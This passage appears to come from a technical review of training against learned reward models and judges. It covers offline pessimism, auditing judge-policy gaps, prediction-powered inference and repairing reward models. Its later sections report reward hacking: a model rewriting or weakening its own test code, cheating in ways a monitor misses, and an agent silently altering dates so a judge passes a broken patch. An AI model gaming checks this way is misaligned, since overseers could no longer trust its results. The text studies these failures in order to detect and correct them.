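NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. Its averages over whole benchmarks were lower than those of the best conservative methods that also use a world model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method with a world model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL simulated robots | 80.1 | 83.6 |
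| NeoRL simulated robots | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The results across datasets partly support the slot-machine argument. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor behaviour policies and on 5 of 7 from middling policies with moderate variety. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets from middling policies that covered a narrow range of behaviour. Narrow data are consistent with many possible environments, and 100 similarly trained networks may not represent them well.

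Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY with an added uncertainty penalty. Small penalties left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at 79.8 or 80.4, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The right size varied by dataset, and Ni and colleagues chose their other settings by testing policies in the true environment. Their results show that strong pessimism is often unnecessary, but not how an offline developer could tell when.

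The benefit of adapting after deployment is also less certain than that of long rollouts. A version of the policy that used only the current state scored 75.8 on the D4RL robots, not far below the full version's 80.1. On NeoRL it did slightly better than the full version, 66.8 against 64.7. Removing the history ruined the policy only in the mazes.

### Training against a frozen reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a frozen reward model is offline in its rewards, even though the policy generates new answers online at every step. The preference labels are a fixed dataset, so the new answers add no information about what people prefer. An answer that the reward model overrates at the first step is still overrated at the ten-thousandth.

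The correspondence explains several limits that developers already use. A KL budget keeps the policy near known behaviour, as many offline methods do. An ensemble's lowest score stands in for a lower confidence bound. Dai and colleagues lower the critic's values for implausible tokens, a method close to CQL. The language-model case is easier because the result of adding a token to a text is known exactly. A chatbot that gives a single answer therefore needs no world model, and only the reward can be wrong.

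The one-step proof applies to this case if each possible answer counts as an option. Its coverage condition then requires the labelled answers to include some that resemble the best ones. If annotators compared only short, informal explanations, a pessimistic method cannot safely learn that a careful proof would be better. The proof's other condition, that the margin exceeds the error, fails when all the reward models in an ensemble share a mistake.

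Many systems are partly offline. For example, a coding agent might learn about correctness online, by running its patches through real tests, but about readability offline, from a frozen judge's scores. A developer might then reasonably apply pessimism only to the judge's scores.

### Which approach suits which task

The choice depends mainly on when real feedback can arrive.

| | Online limits | Offline pessimism | Bayesian adaptation |
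|---|---|---|---|
| What the method bounds | How far the policy moves, how much a learned score counts, or how long a rollout runs between real checks | The value of actions that the data support poorly | How far a simulated rollout continues once the world models disagree |
| What corrects errors | New real data during training | Nothing during training; low estimates limit the harm | The policy's own experience after deployment |
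| What the data must cover | Enough to begin; the policy can collect the rest | The states and actions of a good policy | Enough to identify a realistic range of possible worlds |
| When it suits | Real trials are affordable and mistakes are reversible | Mistakes are costly and competent people or policies produced the data | The data are poor or moderately varied, and the policy can safely try things during the task |
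| Main weakness | Exploitation between checks | Misses better actions that nobody tried | Weak on narrow data; pays for its exploration in real use |

A project can also move from one approach to the other. A team might train a robot on recordings with a strong penalty, then relax the penalty as supervised trials supply new data. A small amount of feedback can be enough to change the learner's choice. In the repair example, if B kept working 75% of the time, its lower bound would overtake A's after about 50 trials in total, 46 of them new, and a pessimistic learner would then switch to B.

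## Spending real feedback on audits and corrections

A small amount of grounded feedback can also help a lot when a policy trains against a learned component. The developer has to use some of it to measure how wrong the component is, and can use the rest to correct the component.

### Auditing the current policy

The developer sets aside some tasks as an *audit set*, whose true results training never uses. Each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) attempts these tasks. The learned component scores the attempts, and a real test or a human expert checks them. The *gap* is the average learned score minus the average true result.

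Developers can reuse the same tasks, but they have to label new answers from the current policy. They can reweight labels on an earlier policy's answers by how likely the current policy is to give each answer compared with the earlier one, but this soon fails as the policies diverge. For example, 400 old labels are worth only about 40 new ones if the χ² divergence between the two policies is 9.

Suppose the developer audits 400 answers at each of three checkpoints.

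| Training step | Judge's pass rate | True pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72% | 66% | 6 points |
| 400 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 600 | 88% | 61% | 27 points |

The judge's scores keep rising, but the policy gets worse after step 400. Only the audit makes this visible, just as the problem with Zhou's self-judging model was visible only when its answers were checked against the answer key. Each gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 3 points. A rise from 12 to 27 is therefore very unlikely to be chance, though a rise from 12 to 14 easily could be.

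The gap can also hide errors that cancel. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of answers and wrongly fails another 10% has a gap of zero. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that false passes matter more when a judge evaluates finished agents, because a false pass can lead to a broken agent being shipped, while a false failure only leads to a retry. During training, false failures also push the policy away from correct answers, so the developer should track both error rates.

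Checking a learned component requires evidence that does not share its blind spots. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts model ratings in place of human ones for well-defined, low-stakes questions, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for areas such as safety and mental health.

### Why the best-scoring checkpoint disappoints

A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest learned score would choose step 600, the worst of the three. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) calls this problem the *winner's curse*, in which optimising against a model's predictions favours options that the model overrates. Scoring more answers with the judge would not remove this bias.

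Choosing a checkpoint by its audit results avoids the judge's bias, but the winner's audit score still overstates its quality. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 68%, and the developer audits 100 answers from each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the highest of the ten is about 75% on average, an apparent gain of 7 points that is due to luck.

*Sample splitting* removes this error from the estimate. The developer chooses a checkpoint using one set of audited answers, then measures it on a different set. In the example, the second measurement averages 68%. Splitting does not improve the choice of checkpoint, however. Bastani and colleagues point out that correcting the estimate for an ineffective policy does not produce a better policy.

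Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, improve the software around a language-model agent without changing the model's weights. They use three separate sets of tasks. They look for weaknesses on the first set, accept a change only if it raises the score on the second by more than 5 points, and report results on the third. One rival method they tested raised the average score by 6.1 points on the tuning tasks but only 2.3 points on unseen tasks.

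An audit set becomes less reliable with reuse in the same way. If the developer uses the same tasks to decide when to stop, which checkpoint to keep and which repair to accept, they are indirectly training on those tasks. The final figure has to come from tasks that were not used in any earlier decision.

### Combining the judge's scores with an audit

A judge can score thousands of answers cheaply but with bias, while an audit is unbiased but small. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them. In the form that Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe, the estimated true average is

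$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average score over *N* answers. The second is the judge's average error on *n* audited answers, where *y_i* is the true result and *f_i* is the judge's score. If the audited answers are a random sample from the same policy and tasks, the second term cancels the judge's bias on average.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. In an audit of 400 of them, 16% are false passes and 4% are false failures. The judge's pass rate is therefore 12 points too high, and the corrected rate is 68%.

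The error *y* − *f* is −1 for a false pass, +1 for a false failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16 + 0.04 − 0.12² = 0.186. The judge's own scores have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.186}{400}+\frac{0.16}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The audited labels alone would give √(0.68 × 0.32/400), or 2.3 points, so the 10,000 judged answers have added almost nothing. The judge's scores alone would give a 95% range of about 79% to 81%, which is much narrower but excludes the truth.

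*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that each additional judged example reduces the variance without adding bias. The reduction is small here. Judging a million answers instead of 10,000 would lower the standard error only from 2.19 to 2.15 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit.

The correction applies to the average and does not identify which answers are false passes, so it cannot repair a training reward. For example, subtracting 12 points from every score would change nothing under GRPO.

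### When a judge saves labels

A judge reduces the number of labels needed only if it makes few errors. Cowen-Breen and colleagues also describe a version of the formula above for weaker judges, which multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ in both terms. Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 removes the judge's scores. The developer can estimate the best weight from the audit.

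The true pass rate is 68% throughout the table, with 400 audited answers and 10,000 judged ones. The last two columns show how many labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| False passes | False failures | Standard error at λ = 1 | Equivalent labels at λ = 1 | Equivalent labels at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 1.2 points | 1,520 | 1,610 |
| 16% | 4% | 2.2 points | 450 | 540 |
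| 21% | 9% | 2.7 points | 300 | 420 |

The judge in the first row nearly quadruples the value of the audit. With the judge in the last row, the unweighted formula is worse than ignoring the judge.

How much a judge helps depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the true results. With the best weight and unlimited judged answers, each label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in its tests made the human sample about 1.5 times as valuable. The judge in the worked example has a ρ² of only 0.26.

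Many real judges fall short too. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with about 55,000 human choices between two chatbot answers and found 68% agreement. If the humans and the judge each preferred either side half the time, ρ² would be about 0.13, and 400 human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts would be as informative as about 460 human labels alone. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports accuracies from 54% to 84% for 32 judges on the benchmark JudgeBench. Under the same assumption, the best judge would make 400 human labels as informative as about 740, and the worst would add almost nothing.

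### Random and targeted audits

A random audit estimates how often the component is wrong. A targeted audit checks answers where errors seem likely, such as those with unusually high scores or those on which an ensemble disagrees. It finds more mistakes to learn from, but its raw error rate does not estimate the error rate across all the policy's answers.

Suppose an ensemble flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. The judge is wrong on 50% of the flagged answers and 10% of the others, or 14% overall. Auditing 200 answers from each group would find about 120 mistakes, compared with about 56 in a random sample of 400. But the raw error rate among the audited answers would be 30%, more than twice the true rate.

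The developer can correct this by weighting each audited answer by one divided by its chance of selection. Here each flagged answer counts as 5 and each of the others as 45, which brings the estimate back to 14%. Its standard error is 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 for the random sample, so this audit finds more mistakes but estimates the error rate slightly less precisely. If the developer audits only flagged answers, no weighting can recover the error rate among the rest.

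Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, use these weights to rank language models when earlier results determine which pairs people compare next. They need less random sampling when the judge is better, but they prove that reliable estimates always require some if the judge is imperfect. In synthetic experiments, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%.

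Random audits can miss rare exploits. If a policy cheats in 1% of its answers, a random sample of 400 will almost certainly include a case, but if it cheats in 0.1%, the chance of including one is only 33%. Developers therefore need random audits to track the overall gap and targeted audits to search for new kinds of cheating.

### When the gap widens

The response that uses the least real feedback is to stop training and return to a checkpoint from before the gap widened. This removes the exploit from the policy but leaves the error in the learned component, so another run against the same component may produce the exploit again.

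A more lasting repair is to label the current policy's outputs, which contain the behaviour that the component misjudges, and retrain the component on the old and new labels together. Labels used for the repair no longer count as an audit, so the developer needs separate labels to check whether the repair worked.

Repairing a judge may only require a new rubric. Quinn and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a judge's rubric, using records of agents whose true success was known. On customer-service tasks, this reduced the judge's false-pass rate from 17.3% to 11.5%. That difference came from three cases, and the improvement in overall agreement with the true results was not statistically significant. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model grading existing records, so the result does not show how the new rubric would hold up as a training reward.

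### Searching for a reward model's failures

A developer can also look for errors before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang's REFORM method (*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, 2025) uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search.

REFORM finds good answers that the reward model underrates by starting with a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. At each step, it picks one of the most likely next tokens that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. It finds bad answers that the reward model overrates by starting with a model trained on reversed preferences and picking tokens that raise the reward. It keeps an answer only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other answer in the original pair. It then adds these pairs, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrains the reward model.

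Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only the 5% of original pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. This increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while a competing method used 340,296. The retrained reward models were more robust on average when answers contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but not when harmful words appeared in capitals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs each, drops this small could be due to chance.

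The search avoids the cost of new human labels but therefore adds no grounded feedback. It assumes that the model trained on people's preferences writes good answers. If that model and the reward model learned the same rater bias, such as a liking for long lists, the search may not expose it. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the answers the search finds, and they do not claim that it finds every failure. For a developer with few labels, REFORM may be most useful for choosing which answers to show to reviewers.

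### Repairing a reward or a world model from comparisons

A reward function written by hand may need only a few corrections. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the original function and learns a correction *g*:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the trainer optimises a policy for the current reward, and a reviewer compares its rollouts with those of a reference policy. Training fits the correction *g* to these comparisons but keeps it near zero where the original reward already ranks the two rollouts correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the training objective favours lowering the worse rollout's score over raising the other's. For example, in a traffic simulation that rewards average speed, self-driving cars learn to block an on-ramp, which keeps other cars off the motorway. The correction can penalise blocking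 the ramp and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

On four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, within the budgets tested, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. However, a program generated the preferences from the known true reward. A human reviewer might struggle to compare two whole rollouts in the insulin task, where each rollout lasts up to 5,760 steps. On that task, training for longer against the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so a repaired reward still needs audits.

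Comparisons can also correct a world model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, ask which of two simulated rollouts is more realistic. Asking which is better could reinforce the error, because a reviewer might prefer an agent that reaches the exit of a maze quickly by walking through a wall. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the world model gives to the state changes in rollout σ, the modelled chance of preferring σ₀ to σ₁ is

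$$P(\sigma_0\succ\sigma_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}$$

Training on the reviewer's choices therefore makes the world model more likely to predict realistic state changes. RENEW starts more rollouts in states where an ensemble of world models disagrees. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves in 5×5 mazes from 83.8% to 96.5%. Starting rollouts from uniformly chosen states raised it to 89.7%. In 20×20 mazes, RENEW raised accuracy from 87.9% to 94.9%. If errors were independent, this would increase the chance of simulating 20 moves without a mistake from about 8% to 35%.

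Comparisons carry much less information than real experience. Learning a world model from scratch took around a million comparisons to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. The labels again came from a program that knew the correct answer. People can easily spot an agent walking through a wall, but they would probably miss a simulated bank balance that should have changed and didn't. When the real environment is available, running the action there is usually a better use of the budget than collecting comparisons.

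### Confining what the policy learns from cheating

Penalising detected cheating can teach a policy to cheat in ways that the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged. GRAFT adds two sets of parameters to a model, called *retain* and *forget*. Rollouts that a monitor flags as cheating update only the forget parameters, while all other rollouts update both sets. After training, the developer deletes the forget parameters. To make sure the model works without them, the developer also trains it on separate tasks with only the retain parameters switched on.

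One test of GRAFT used an 8-billion-parameter model that had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also returned the code that tested its answer, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor caught tests rewritten to pass everything, but missed tests that left out the rule against using a number twice. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped rewriting the whole test and instead removed that rule in about 26% of its answers. With GRAFT, it rewrote tests in up to 38% of its answers during training, but cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero once the forget parameters were removed. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training.

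One likely reason is that a policy already earning full reward through a detectable cheat gains nothing by finding an undetectable one. This protection could fail if undetectable cheating were common from the start. GRAFT also worked in six toy settings with a much smaller model, although there it included some penalties. In two of those settings, leaving out the practice that used only the retain parameters ruined performance on the real task.

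In a separate test, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on roughly 30% of them. Without that instruction, the methods differed little. Each method had only one training run.

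Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as limited to small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement-learning tasks involved a single answer rather than a long session, and no monitor was a language-model judge. GRAFT often improved the intended skill less than a penalty did. If nearly every rollout is a cheat, the model has almost no honest successes to learn from. Deleting the forget parameters can also remove useful skills, and the resulting model did not produce most of the training rollouts, so a developer should audit it after the deletion.

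### A stop-and-refresh rule for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent trains mostly against a learned model that predicts whether a patch will pass its tests, because running them all would take too long. A simple rule could be:

1. Before training, set aside two groups of repositories, one for audits and one for the final measurement.
2. Every 50 steps, run the real tests on 400 randomly chosen patches by the current agent for the audit repositories. Have an engineer read some of those that pass.
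3. Stop if false passes are at least 5 points more common than at the start and a second random sample confirms it.
4. Return to the last checkpoint before the rise. Run real tests on the stopped agent's patches for training issues, including those that the learned model was least sure about, and retrain the model on the old and new results.
5. Resume only if the retrained model also rejects the bad patches that the stopped agent writes for the audit repositories.
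6. At the end, choose a checkpoint by its audit results and measure it once on the final group.

The second sample in step 3 guards against false alarms. If the false-pass rate stays at 10% of patches, chance alone will produce a 5-point rise in about 1% of checks. Without the second sample, these rises could stop as many as one in six runs of 20 checks.

In the date-parser example, the agent might learn to avoid the crash by silently changing 29 February to 28 February. The learned model accepts the patch because the error is gone, but the patch fails a real test that compares the dates. After retraining on such failures, the model should reject similar patches. If the real tests check only for a crash, the patch will pass them too, and the engineer who reads it has to add the missing test before training resumes.
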